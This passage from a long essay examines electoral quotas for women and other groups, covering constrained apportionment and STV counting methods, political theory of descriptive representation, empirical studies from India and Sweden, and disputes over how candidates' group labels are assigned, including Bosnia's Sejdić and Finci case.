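After rounding, A has three women and three men, and B has two of each, so both parties contribute to the balance. But the method doesn't always stay this close to the ideal fractions. Mathieu and Verdugo prove that for any number of seats, however large, there are elections in which the total difference is at least that number.

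Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024) add districts as a third dimension in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*. In their method, the seats for women from a given list in a given district are

(votes for those women) × (district's multiplier) × (list's multiplier) × (women's multiplier),

rounded down, and the men's seats follow the same formula. Sometimes no multipliers give every total exactly. Under mild conditions, a solution exists if the totals for dimension i may be off by up to αᵢ seats and

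1/(α₁ + 2) + 1/(α₂ + 2) + 1/(α₃ + 2) ≤ 1.

For example, every district, list and gender total could be off by up to one seat, or the district totals could be exact, with list totals off by up to one seat and gender totals by up to four. When Cembrano and colleagues applied the method to Chile's 2021 votes, the deviations were much smaller than these limits.

This method makes the whole convention more proportional, but results in individual districts can differ more from the local vote. Cembrano and colleagues consider it a reasonable compromise to guarantee a seat to the candidate with the most votes in each district and exclude lists with less than 3 percent of the vote. Their simulation can't show how parties would have formed their lists or how people would have voted under the new rules.

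Chilean voters rejected the convention's draft constitution in September 2022, and more than 68 percent of voters in Valais rejected their assembly's draft in 2024. People were voting on the texts, so neither result shows whether they supported the quotas. When Chile's parties began a second attempt, they again agreed on equal numbers of women and men.

### Quotas in a transferable-vote count

Under the single transferable vote (STV), which doesn't score committees, a candidate wins a seat once her votes reach a threshold. Votes above the threshold pass to the voters' next choices. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the one with the fewest votes drops out and her votes pass on in the same way. Election rules usually call the threshold a "quota", but it is unrelated to quotas for groups.

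Hill (1998), who wrote the counting program certified for Church of England elections, explains in *STV with constraints* how a count can include quotas for groups. The traditional method has two rules:

- Once a group has reached its maximum, officials exclude its remaining candidates as soon as possible.
- Once a group has only as many candidates left as its minimum requires, officials "guard" those who don't yet have a seat. If one of them has the fewest votes, the lowest unguarded candidate drops out instead.

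Hill gives an example with two seats, two men (A and B) and two women (C and D). Nineteen voters rank A, B, D; eight rank C, D; and three rank D, C. The threshold is ten votes.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 19 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| A wins, and nine surplus votes pass to B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Without quotas: D drops out | 10 | 9 | 11 | – |
| With one man and one woman required: B drops out | 10 | – | 8 | 12 |

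Without quotas, A and C win. They are a man and a woman, so they already meet the requirement. With the quotas, however, A and D win. B can't win once A has the only seat for a man, so B drops out first and B's nine votes go to D.

Under a rule that scores committees, the committee with the highest score still wins under the constraints if it is admissible. Some organisers have wanted STV to work in the same way. Colin Rosenstiel and colleagues devised a method for the Liberal Democrats' internal elections that first runs an ordinary count and accepts the result if it meets the minimum for each gender. Otherwise, it repeats the count with more seats to determine which candidates of the under-represented gender to add, and with fewer seats to determine whom to remove.

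Hill considers it wrong to accept the ordinary result. D dropped out of that count because she seemed least likely to win, but under the quotas B had no chance. The ballots support Hill in this case, as 22 of the 30 voters prefer D to C. Still, C would find it hard to accept losing the seat because of a quota for women when she would have won without it.

A count can fail when several quotas apply at once. The Church of England's 1981 regulations applied each quota separately. Hill gives an example with three seats, of which at least two must go to women and at least two to Black candidates. Two Black men, two white women and one Black woman stand. If the Black woman has the fewest votes, neither quota prevents her elimination, because two women and two Black candidates would remain. But once she is eliminated, meeting both quotas would take four seats. The 1990 regulations gave no rule for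 such cases and left them to the presiding officer.

Hill's solution is to list all the permitted divisions of the seats before the count and cross them off as they become impossible. He illustrates it with a disguised and simplified version of a real election, in which 28 candidates stood for 14 seats. The winners had to be seven men and seven women, and also seven English, six Scottish and one Welsh. There were eight possible divisions. After a Welsh man won the first seat, four remained:

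| English men | English women | Scottish men | Scottish women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Next, two English men and two English women won, which ruled out the first two rows. One of the three Scottish women then dropped out, which ruled out the last row. Officials now had to guard the other two Scottish women and exclude the two remaining English men. Hill thinks few people would have noticed this without the list.

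The list of possible combinations can become far too long. In *STV with multiple constraints*, Otten (2001) gives the example of 20 seats and 30 groups of two candidates each, which produces about 3³⁰, or 200 trillion, combinations before the quotas rule any out. Otten's method instead keeps a minimum and a maximum for each group and updates them after every step. For example, if six Scots must win and only two Scottish women remain, the minimum for Scottish men rises to four. Officials must elect and exclude candidates one at a time, because each change can affect who needs protection.

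Otten expects this to work for any election with two attributes, but it can miss a conflict. Suppose five seats must go to one person from each of five regions and one from each of five professions. Three regions have only doctors and lawyers, while the other two have only teachers, farmers and engineers. There is one candidate for each available combination of region and profession. No committee fits, because the first three regions must fill three seats from two professions that get only one seat each. But every region has candidates from at least two professions, and every profession has candidates in at least two regions, so Otten's rules never change a minimum or maximum. A safer program would use the algorithms described earlier to check after each step whether an admissible committee still exists.

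More recent software can also guard and exclude candidates. An update to one vote-counting program, *Implement constraints (guard-doom method) for CLI*, lets organisers enter a minimum, a maximum and a list of candidates for each group.

### Who sets the constraints, and when

In all these elections, the constraints were in place before anyone cast a ballot for a candidate.

| Election | Who set the constraints | When |
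|---|---|---|
| Appel Citoyen | Participants in an open vote, from the board's proposals | Three months before the primary |
| Chile's gender parity | Lawmakers | 14 months before the election |
| Democratit | The party, in its constitution | Before the primary |
| Some Church of England elections | Parliament | By an earlier Act |

Hill advises against constraints in STV whenever organisers can avoid them, because voters should decide whom they want. Kitchener (1999), in a reply also called *STV with constraints*, objects that the voters have usually set the rules themselves. Kitchener adds that where people vote along party lines, rule changes should perhaps need more than a simple majority, so that the party in power can't rewrite the rules to its advantage. Hill responds that the rules often come from Parliament or from earlier voters, and today's voters can't change them during the election.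 He would rather require a mix of candidates and let the voters choose the winners.

The Representation Pact only partly answers Hill's objection. At most 347 of the 1,308 people who voted in the primaries had taken part in the vote on quotas, so at least 961 voted under rules that others had chosen. The board had also decided which quotas to propose. Rochel and Evéquoz say the board considered other criteria, and they mention income, education and occupation as possibilities. They suggest the movement could have asked its members for proposals.

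Voters could instead approve a quota for a limited time. In 2019, the parliament of the canton of Neuchâtel nearly adopted a rule that would have required equal numbers of women and men for three elections, or 12 years. The rule would have needed voters' approval to take effect, and would have expired after that period unless they renewed it.

Evéquoz and colleagues recommend choosing the quotas before anyone knows who will stand, so that people vote on the kind of committee they want rather than for or against particular candidates. But at that point nobody knows how many people from each group will stand, so a minimum can leave voters no choice, as it did for the over-65s in Monthey. Organisers could prevent this by announcing in advance that they will lower a minimum if a group has too few candidates for a real contest.

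## Which groups should be represented, and why

Appel Citoyen set quotas for gender, age and region but not for income, education or occupation. An algorithm could have enforced quotas for any of these attributes, or even for left-handedness. Political theorists call it descriptive representation when committee members share the characteristics or experience of the people they represent. To choose which quotas to set, organisers need to know why this kind of representation matters.

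For much of the twentieth century, campaigners for democracy fought mainly for the right to vote (Phillips, 2017). Most theory about who should sit in the assembly is more recent and began as a reply to an objection.

### Resembling people and acting for them

Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes "standing for" people, which means resembling them, from "acting for" them. A woman on a town council shares her gender with half of the town, but nobody can tell from this how she will vote on childcare. Voters can also remove a representative for her actions, but nobody can hold her accountable for attributes such as gender.

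Early research on legislators supported Pitkin. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) describes two such studies. In the 1970s, New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other American state, but Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little interest in a political career. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that electing more Black members would not necessarily advance the tangible interests of Black Americans.

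Anne Phillips set out the best-known defence of group representation in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). She distinguishes a politics of ideas, in which voters judge representatives by their policies and a representative's sex or race hardly matters, from a politics of presence, in which those attributes do matter. She wants both, because parties offer ideas in packages, and a group that had no part in assembling them may find that none covers its concerns. She adds that members of a disadvantaged group usually argue for it more vigorously than outsiders do, that their presence has symbolic value, and that discussion with them can produce policies nobody had proposed before the election.

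Iris Marion Young agreed with Pitkin that similarity "says nothing about what the representative does", but thought that people in a similar social position share a perspective. A perspective, unlike an opinion, is a starting point from which people notice certain problems and ask certain questions. Two Black legislators may both immediately see how a policing bill would affect Black neighbourhoods and still vote on opposite sides.

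Melissa Williams relies more on history in *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998). Black Americans had good reason to mistrust white representatives after generations of mistreatment, and a group's memory of discrimination affects how it understands its position today.

Mansbridge points out that most of Pitkin's argument concerns an assembly that copies the whole population in miniature, which only a lottery could produce. A quota only raises the share of a few groups that ordinary elections leave out, and the candidates still have to win votes. Mansbridge accepts Pitkin's premise that a representative's main job is to advance her constituents' interests, and asks when resembling them helps her do it.

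### When shared experience helps

Mansbridge's answer is a "contingent yes", which depends on four conditions.

The first reason to represent a group is mistrust between its members and the people who usually govern them. Claudine Gay found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such difference, so the argument from mistrust seems weaker for gender than for race, at least in the United States.

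The second condition is that the group's interests are still "uncrystallized", meaning that parties have not yet taken positions on them. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms tried to use an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat the amendment. The flag had not been an issue when she was elected, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it, but Black voters could reasonably have expected her to react as they would.

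The other two conditions don't depend on what representatives do. If a law once kept a group from voting, its absence from government can still suggest that its members are unfit to rule. Seeing them in office changes this impression, and Mansbridge cares more about changing it among the powerful than within the group. The other condition is that members of a group doubt that the political system is theirs. Having members in the assembly can then make its decisions more legitimate in the group's eyes.

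Pitkin's objection has little force against these last two benefits, since they come from presence alone. But they do require the person in the seat to hold real power, which women elected under quotas in India do not always have. The case for a quota also weakens as conditions improve. *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) argues that the effort people put into descriptive representation should rise and fall with the need for it.

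### Choosing among the possible groups

A 1974 American law required the citizens on local health boards to be "broadly representative" of the area's social, economic, linguistic and racial populations. James Morone and Theodore Marmor objected that there is no natural limit to the groups such a requirement could cover. They wrote that representing left-handers or redheads would defy common sense, and asked whether Lithuanians, Italians, Jews and the uneducated should be represented.

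Mansbridge replies that even left-handers have a claim to representation in the right setting. A committee that discusses the design of surgical instruments should hear from them because they know something the others don't. If their interests conflict with those of right-handers, they also need votes on their side in proportion to their numbers, but right-handed members can cast those votes. A right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has enough reason to vote for their interests.

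A group whose views a committee needs may get them heard without a quota, so Mansbridge adds three questions. Does something in the electoral process give the group fewer seats than chance would? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to represent themselves? If all three answers are yes, the group is a good candidate for a quota. Williams uses two criteria, present inequality and a history of discrimination. Mansbridge notes that under these criteria alone, Asian Americans, Latinos, people aged 18 to 21 and people without property would also qualify.

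These proposals contain four tests, which the table applies to a country like the United States or Britain.

| Attribute | Past exclusion | Present disadvantage | Distinct experience | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women could not vote | Women hold fewer seats | Yes, for example of sexual harassment | Most public bodies |
| Ethnicity | Severe for some groups, absent for others | Varies by group | Often, for example of policing | Most public bodies |
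| Age | The young got the vote late | The young hold few seats | Yes, but it changes with age | Pensions, climate, constitutions |
| Class | Property rules barred the poor from voting | Workers hold few seats | Yes | Most public bodies |
| Religion | Laws once barred some faiths from office | Varies by faith | Sometimes | Schools, family law |
| Left-handedness | None in politics | Slight | Narrow | Design of tools |

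Women pass all four tests. Some ethnic groups, such as Black Americans, also pass, but a prosperous community of recent immigrants may have a distinct experience and no history of exclusion in the country. A quota for "ethnic minorities" as a whole treats these groups' claims as equal.

The case for representing class is about as strong as the case for gender, yet quotas for workers are rare. One possible reason is that parties have long competed over economic interests, so workers can vote for a policy without needing a fellow worker to carry it out. This helps less with issues the parties have never taken up, such as how a benefits office treats people. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, Mansbridge (2015) again argues that the answer depends on historical context, and warns that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from whether those legislators are able and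 willing to promote good policy.

The tests conflict most on age. Young adults could not vote until fairly recently, and they will live longest under a new constitution. But everyone who lives long enough belongs to each age group in turn, so a shortage of young members doesn't disadvantage the same people for life. The over-65s in Monthey, who got four of the 17 places, had no history of exclusion, so their claim has to rest on their experience of old age, which one or two members might have been enough to provide.

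Religion is hard to classify because it is partly a set of beliefs, which parties can represent like other ideas, but it can also mark a community that suffered discrimination whatever its members believed. Left-handers fail the historical test because nobody barred them from voting or standing for office, although schools forced many of them to write with their right hands.

The tests are easier to reconcile if relevance and distinct experience are used to decide whether a committee needs to hear from a group, and past exclusion and present disadvantage to decide whether that requires a quota. A hospital can invite a left-handed surgeon to join its instruments committee, but a group that voters or party leaders have long passed over can't rely on being chosen.

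### Whether women leaders act for women

Much of the evidence on Pitkin's objection comes from India. A constitutional amendment in the early 1990s reserved a third of village council seats and a third of council head positions for women. Each council covers several villages and about 10,000 people. Officials randomly chose which councils had to have a woman as head, so any later difference between these councils and the others is probably an effect of the reservation.

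Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 villages in a district of Rajasthan. They measured what women and men wanted by the requests each group had made to the council, and counted what had been built or repaired over about two years.

| | Women's requests (%) | Men's requests (%) | Reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
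|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking water | 31 | 17 | 23.8 facilities | 14.7 facilities |
| West Bengal: roads | 31 | 25 | 41% in good condition | 23% in good condition |
| Rajasthan: drinking water | 54 | 43 | 7.3 facilities | 4.7 facilities |
| Rajasthan: roads | 13 | 23 | 90% in good condition | 98% in good condition |

The percentages of requests refer to public works only. In both states, councils with a reserved post provided more drinking water, which women requested more often than men. The results for roads are more telling because they differed between the states, as women's preferences did. Councils with a reserved post did more for roads in West Bengal, where women wanted them more than men did and did much of the paid work on them, and less in Rajasthan, where women wanted them less than men did. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, because reservation made no clear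 difference to it even though men in West Bengal requested it far more often than women.

Female heads were no more responsive than male heads to what women in a particular village had asked for. Chattopadhyay and Duflo conclude that female heads served women better because they wanted the same things. This is much like Moseley-Braun's reaction to the flag. It is also a reply to Pitkin, since it suggests that who a representative is can affect what she does.

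The study compares councils with and without a woman as head. Both kinds reserved a third of their ordinary seats for women, so the comparison doesn't show what a quota for ordinary members achieves. The estimates are also imprecise. In West Bengal, the true difference in water facilities could plausibly be anything from 1 to 17.

A much larger study did not find the same effect. Green, Singh and Sood, in *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, examined 4,351 councils in Rajasthan, where lotteries in 2005 and 2010 decided which posts to reserve. Between 2011 and 2014, unreserved councils completed an average of 51.6 projects under a national scheme that guarantees paid work to rural households. The estimated effect was −0.03 projects for reservation in 2005 and −0.86 for reservation in 2010, neither distinguishable from zero. For water conservation,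 the 2010 estimate rules out a gain of more than about 10 percent, whereas Chattopadhyay and Duflo had found 56 percent more drinking water facilities in the same state. Even councils with four reserved terms in a row did not differ from those with none.

The two studies measure different things, and a jobs scheme may leave a head less room for their own priorities than the earlier budgets did. But Green and colleagues also found no clear effect on schools or children's health in 2019, and the smaller studies they review disagree. The early result may have been right for its time and place, but it is no longer safe to assume that reserving a post for a woman will change what a council does.

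One reason may be that many of these women don't govern. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, had callers phone about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan. In reserved seats, only 9 percent of calls reached the elected woman, and male relatives answered 85 percent. In open seats, 76 percent of calls reached the head. A man may answer the family's phone without running the council, but the gap is very large. In the city of Jaipur, 32 percent of calls to reserved seats reached the elected woman.

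They also tested whether using quotas makes them unnecessary later, with data from four rounds of elections in more than 25,000 councils. In Rajasthan, women were no more likely to win an open seat if it had been reserved for women in the previous term. In Uttar Pradesh, they were only 1 to 4 percentage points more likely to win, on a base of 15 to 19 percent. An earlier study of Mumbai had found a gain of at least 15 points. Voters can hardly learn that women govern well if they deal with the elected woman's husband instead. Chauchard, Brule and Heinze argue that politicians introduced the reservations to protect the power of male elites, which would make the husbands' role less surprising.

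### Whether quotas sacrifice merit

A quota can force organisers to pass over a better candidate. Mansbridge argues that the loss depends on why a group has so few seats. If its members lack a skill the job requires, a quota will lower quality. If the cause is money, party networks or prejudice, there should be many capable people whom the usual process overlooks, and choosing them hardly lowers quality.

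Sweden's Social Democrats provided a test in 1993, when the national party ordered all local branches to alternate women and men on their lists. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) followed politicians in 290 municipalities from 1982 to 2014. They counted a politician as competent if she earned more than expected for her age, education, occupation and place of residence, by a larger margin than the median politician in her party. Among men, higher earnings went with higher scores on the Swedish army's tests of reasoning and leadership, which gives some support to this otherwise odd measure of political talent.

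The quota raised women's share of the party's seats by about 10 percentage points on average. Besley and colleagues compared municipalities where that share rose a lot with those where it rose little. A 10-point rise increased the share of men who were competent by 4.4 points, from an average of about 50 percent. The estimate is 2.5 points without an adjustment for local trends. The share of women who were competent did not change detectably, although the data can't rule out a change of a few points in either direction.

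Besley and colleagues attribute the improvement among men to changes in local party leadership. Local leaders strongly influence the list, and a weak leader may prefer mediocre colleagues because capable ones, though they win votes, threaten his position. The quota left fewer places for these mediocre allies and brought in women who wanted a share of power. Many mediocre leaders left, and their successors chose better candidates. The price of diversity can't capture this kind of effect because it compares committees drawn from a fixed list of candidates, and the Swedish quota changed the list.

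The Indian results are less favourable. In the West Bengal councils, heads in reserved posts had 7.1 years of schooling on average, compared with 9.9 in other posts, and only 11 percent had sat on a council before, compared with 43 percent. *Does female reservation affect long-term political outcomes?*, which uses 15 years of data from across India, found that reservation lowered the quality of leaders and often of services. It also found that women took more part in politics and that people were better able to hold leaders to account. Swedish parties evidently had enough able women to choose from. Where girls get less schooling than boys, some loss of experience is likely at first, because a quota changes who sits on the council long before schooling becomes equal.

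### Differences within a group

A quota for women can suggest that any woman speaks for all women. This idea rests on essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some essential nature. It also has the awkward implication that if men can't represent women, women can't represent men, so a female candidate should appeal to only half of the voters.

Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of descriptive representation to be that it can imply that members of a group think alike, and suggests justifying quotas by a group's history instead of its nature. For example, saying that the law kept women out of politics and that the effects persist doesn't imply that women think alike, and it allows the quota to end when the effects do. Electing several members of a group also helps, because they will disagree in public and so give a fuller picture of the group's opinions than one member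 could. In the 1980s, the Black members of Congress included William Gray, who declined to support the Black caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, and George Crockett, who condemned the government for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa.

A related worry is that the seats go to a group's most privileged members. Mansbridge describes a 16-member Illinois commission on the status of women that included one Black woman. It debated a bill requiring a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Many Black women had reason to be torn about the bill, since they needed protection from rape but also knew how courts and police had treated Black men. Mansbridge could not establish how much the commission discussed this conflict, if at all.

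Suzanne Dovi argued in 2002 that, among female, Black or Latino candidates, voters should prefer those who have strong mutual relationships with the worst-off members of their group. Such candidates care what happens to these members, who in turn regard them as their own. This is good advice for voters, but organisers can't easily write it into a constraint, because relationships can't be counted like categories. A joint quota, for example for minority women, can partly serve the same aim. *Women's Good Political Representation* (2023) goes beyond numbers and discusses how to redesign democratic institutions so that they represent women of all political views and backgrounds.

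A quota can make a council less privileged and still pass over the poorest women. In West Bengal, 46 percent of the heads in reserved posts lived below the poverty line, compared with 28 percent of other heads. But *Tokenism or Agency?*, a study of village councils in South India, found that the women who led them came from the upper end of the quality distribution among women.

Voters may also trust a representative because she resembles them and stop checking what she does. One Black member of Congress told Swain that Black voters' loyalty to their incumbents let representatives get away with almost anything. Competition between several candidates from the group reduces this risk, because voters then have to look at something other than race. A quota that reserves exactly as many seats as the group has candidates, as happened in Monthey, removes this competition.

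### Voters' freedom

Hill opposed constraints, arguing that voters should decide whom they want. Every electoral system limits this freedom to some degree. If a town elects one councillor per district, its voters can't fill the council with people from the centre, even if most of them would like to. But unlike a district boundary, a quota specifies what kind of person voters must elect.

Quotas can restrict voters' choice severely or slightly. When the post of head of an Indian village council is reserved for a woman, no man can hold it. If a committee of ten needs at least three women, voters choose which women win and fill the other seven seats as they please. Mansbridge ranks measures by how easily people can change them. Quotas in a constitution are the most rigid, followed by quotas in ordinary law and then in party rules. Public money for campaigns, training for candidates and childcare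 for elected officials are the most flexible. These measures widen voters' choice, but they work more slowly than quotas.

Mansbridge prefers flexible measures because a permanent quota outlasts the conditions that justified it. One such measure is cumulative voting, in which each voter has several votes and may give them all to one candidate. Members of a minority can concentrate their votes to elect someone, or ignore race and gender if they prefer. Illinois used this system until the early 1980s with three seats per district, but the two main parties often put up only three candidates between them, which left voters with no choice.

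If voters freely and repeatedly elect few women, a quota overrides their choice, and its supporters should admit this. Their best reply is that voters choose from the candidates that parties and donors put forward. The experiments on fictional candidates suggest that voters don't generally penalise women, so a quota may often restrict party leaders more than the public.

### What share a group should have

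Suppose a town elects a council of 20. It has 1,000 adult residents, and 250 of them belong to an immigrant community. Only 100 of the 250 are citizens who can vote, while all 750 other residents can. Two of the 40 candidates come from the community. If seats were allocated by share of voters, the community would get two (2.4 before rounding). It would get five by share of residents, or one by share of candidates.

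In politics, a group's share of the candidates is hard to defend as the benchmark for its share of seats, because the obstacles often come before nomination. A committee that matched the candidate pool would reproduce the effects of those obstacles.

The choice between voters and residents is closer. A council governs everyone in the town, and residents who can't vote especially need members who know their situation, because politicians can ignore them without losing votes. But giving a community extra seats for these residents makes votes unequal. If the community's 100 voters chose five members and the other 750 chose fifteen, a vote in the community would count two and a half times as much as one outside it. Letting all residents vote, as Appel Citoyen did in its primaries, removes the conflict.

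Proportionality itself needs a justification. For a pure exchange of views, one member with the relevant experience might seem enough. Mansbridge gives four reasons why a disadvantaged group usually needs more:

- Several members can develop new ideas together.
- A lone member may not dare to dissent, or may fail to convince others that her view is widely shared.
- Much of the work happens in subcommittees, and one person can't sit on all of them.
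- One person can't express the range of opinion within the group.

When the committee votes on conflicts of interest, fairness also requires votes in proportion to numbers.

For a very small group, proportionality can conflict with the aim of giving every group a voice. A community with 2 percent of the population is due 0.4 of a seat on a council of 20. Giving it one seat ensures that someone can speak from its experience, but also gives it two and a half times its proportional share of the votes. If four such communities each got a seat, 8 percent of the population would hold 20 percent of the council. That matters little on an advisory panel, but it could change results on a council that decides by majority. In that case, the organisers might prefer to give some small groups a seat with the right to speak but not to vote.

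Parity is easy to justify for women and men, since it nearly matches their shares of the population. Urbinati, in *Why Parite Is a Better Goal than Quotas*, treats parity as a general criterion of just representation rather than a remedy for a disadvantaged group. For communities of unequal size, parity needs a different argument, for example that two peoples agreed to share a state only if they governed it as equals. Without such an agreement, parity simply gives members of the smaller group more power than everyone else.

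### Whether a disadvantaged group can have a maximum

Any exact quota for two groups limits both of them. When Chile corrected its results to reach gender parity, women lost a net two seats to men, although women were the group that had long been excluded.

Mansbridge's argument does not support such a limit. A quota compensates for something that keeps a group's share below what chance would produce. If women win six of ten seats in an election where men have every advantage, nothing has kept men out, so there is nothing to compensate for. Israel's Democratit party followed this reasoning when it barred male majorities from its list but allowed female ones. Limits on an ethnic or religious minority are worse. Several countries once capped the number of Jewish students at their universities in order to exclude them.

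*Quotas for Men* proposes describing gender quotas as a cap on the dominant group, limiting men to 50 percent. It argues that over-representation lowers quality because too many members come from one part of the population. With two genders, the cap is arithmetically the same as a minimum of 50 percent for women, but men, rather than women, have to show that they deserve their places.

There are two serious arguments for a symmetrical rule. If parity is itself a principle of just representation, as Urbinati holds, a committee of eight women and two men violates it regardless of history. A symmetrical rule may also be easier to pass and to defend in court, and it doesn't label women as the group that needs help. Neither argument applies to an ethnic minority, whose fair share is not half. If a minority's success leaves another excluded group without seats, guaranteeing the second group a minimum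 number of seats solves the problem without singling out the first.

A guaranteed minimum can become a maximum in practice. In the councils that Chattopadhyay and Duflo studied, women headed every council where the post was reserved for them, but only 6.5 percent of the others in West Bengal and 1.7 percent in Rajasthan. If parties and voters come to regard the unreserved posts as men's, women will hold little more than the third they are guaranteed. Organisers can watch for this by reporting separately how many women win seats that the quota did not guarantee.

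If the law requires a symmetrical rule, a range does less harm than exact parity. On a committee of ten, a sixth woman who wins a seat would lose it under exact parity. She would keep it under a minimum of 40 percent for each gender, and only a seventh woman would lose hers.

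## Deciding which candidates belong to a group

Before officials can count the women on a committee, someone has to record which candidates are women. Researchers who model constrained elections usually take these labels as given. In real elections people dispute them, and changing one candidate's label can change who wins.

Suppose a committee of two must include at least one woman. Two men, a and b, get 50 and 45 votes, and two women, c and d, get 40 and 30.

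| Labels | Winners | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | a, c | 90 |
| A clerk records c as a man | a, d | 80 |
| b registers as a woman | a, b | 95 |

The clerk's mistake gives c's seat to d, although nobody changed their vote. The same happens if c leaves the box blank, because she then can't count towards the minimum. If b registers as a woman, two men win and the quota appears to be met. That committee has the most votes of the three, so its score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

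### Four ways to assign a label

The simplest method is to ask the candidates. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) describes how this worked for ethnicity in the former Yugoslavia. Each person chose an affiliation, with no test of language or religion, and other members of the group didn't have to agree. Bosnia's constitution has no rule for determining ethnicity, apparently because its drafters expected this practice to continue. Self-declaration is easy to administer and leaves the decision to the person who knows most about it. However, officials can't tell whether candidates are sincere or are declaring a group because it is convenient.

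Official records are harder to manipulate, and they work well for age and residence, but less well for attributes that people understand in different ways. A 2018 Scottish law set the objective that half of the non-executive members of public boards should be women. Government guidance counted trans women who held a gender recognition certificate towards this objective. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refers to biological sex, so the guidance was wrong. The dispute was over whether a certificate determined who counted towards the objective, not over what was recorded on it.

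A third method relies on the community, whose organisations or elders vouch for a candidate. This makes it hard for complete outsiders to claim a seat, but it also gives power to whoever speaks for the community. Leaders could refuse to recognise a critic, a convert or someone with one parent from elsewhere. Elections can also keep outsiders out if only the community's voters fill its reserved seats, since they are unlikely to elect someone they regard as an impostor. But then officials have to decide which voters belong to the community.

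Finally, a panel can decide whether a candidate belongs to a group. Brazilian universities and public employers use panels to check whether applicants under racial quotas look Black to other people. This suits a quota meant to counter discrimination based on appearance rather than ancestry. But it produces arbitrary results in borderline cases. In 2007 a panel at the University of Brasília examined photographs of identical twins, accepted one as Black and rejected the other.

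The best method therefore depends partly on why the group has a quota. Appearance matters if the quota is meant to offset prejudice, while upbringing and ties to the community matter more if the committee needs members with a particular experience.

### The incentive to change labels

Candidates have more reason to lie about their group when a reserved seat takes far fewer votes to win than an open one. Suppose a council has nine open seats and one seat reserved for a minority. The last winner of an open seat has 500 votes, and the leading minority candidate has 120. A majority candidate with 300 votes loses if he declares his group truthfully, but wins the reserved seat if he claims to belong to the minority. If the leading minority candidate had 490 votes, a false declaration would help only a majority candidate with between 490 and 500 votes.

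A quota that only slightly lowers the elected committee's voter support therefore tends to give candidates little reason to lie. A quota that causes a larger reduction can still be hard to exploit by lying if the attribute is easy to check. The minimum for over-65s in the Swiss primary caused a large reduction in Monthey, but nobody could claim to be over 65 without a matching birth date.

Bosnia's indirect elections create an unusually strong incentive for assembly members to declare a particular ethnicity. Cantonal assemblies elect the upper house of the Federation, one of the country's two main regions. The Central Election Commission's *Instruction on the Process of Implementation of Indirect Elections for Authorities* (2024) sets out how many delegates each canton elects from each group. Goražde Canton, for example, elects one Bosniak, one Croat, one Serb and one person from the "Others".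 Assembly members of each group nominate and elect that group's delegates. If only one member of the assembly has declared as a Croat, that member can nominate himself and cast the only vote.

To limit switching, the Central Election Commission of BiH compares each candidate's declaration with the one the same person made for the direct elections, and rejects the candidate if the two differ. A politician therefore can't win an assembly seat as a Bosniak and move to the upper house as a Croat a few weeks later. But the comparison covers only one election cycle, so the politician can declare as a Croat from the start.

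Money can have a similar effect. In 2020 Brazil's courts required parties to divide public campaign funds and broadcasting time between Black and white candidates in proportion to their numbers. "Black" here includes people who describe themselves as *pardo*, or brown. In that year's municipal elections, thousands of candidates declared a different colour than they had in 2016. Some probably did so for the money. But others switched from Black to white, against the incentive, and many Brazilians could sincerely choose either label, so the number of changed declarations doesn't show how many were false.

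In 2018, parties in the Mexican state of Oaxaca had to nominate equal numbers of women and men in municipal elections. Local activists complained that parties had registered men as trans women to fill places meant for women. The federal electoral tribunal considered 17 of these candidacies and cancelled 15. It kept self-declaration as the normal test of gender, but held that the authorities could act on clear evidence that someone was using a declaration to evade the parity rule.

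This seems a sensible compromise. Demanding proof from everyone would burden honest candidates, above all trans women, whose usual documents may be wrong, but if officials never looked at evidence, a party could meet any quota with false declarations. The tribunal's approach requires those who allege fraud to prove it, though it will miss a candidate who prepares the false declaration early enough.

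### Candidates outside Bosnia's three peoples

The 1995 agreement that ended the Bosnian war included a constitution that divides power between three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Members of smaller minorities and people who declare no affiliation are "Others". The three-member presidency has one member from each constituent people. The House of Peoples, the upper chamber of the national parliament, has 15 members, five from each, so neither body has a seat for Others.

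Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this before the European Court of Human Rights. Both had held prominent public positions, but neither could stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. Because candidates declare their own ethnicity, either man could apparently have become eligible by calling himself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb, so the rule excluded them for refusing to claim an identity they didn't regard as theirs. Declaring no ethnicity would not have helped, because Bosnian law treats a missing declaration as giving up the right to any post that requires one.

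The government argued that the arrangement kept the peace after a devastating war, and that Others could still stand for the lower house and the regional parliaments. The court accepted that the rules had originally served to restore peace. However, it found their continued use disproportionate for three reasons:

- Bosnia had made significant progress since the war. For example, the former enemies had given up their separate control of the armed forces.
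- Other forms of power-sharing were available that would not exclude everyone outside the three peoples.
- Bosnia had promised to bring its election law into line with European standards when it joined the Council of Europe in 2002, and again in an agreement with the European Union in 2008.

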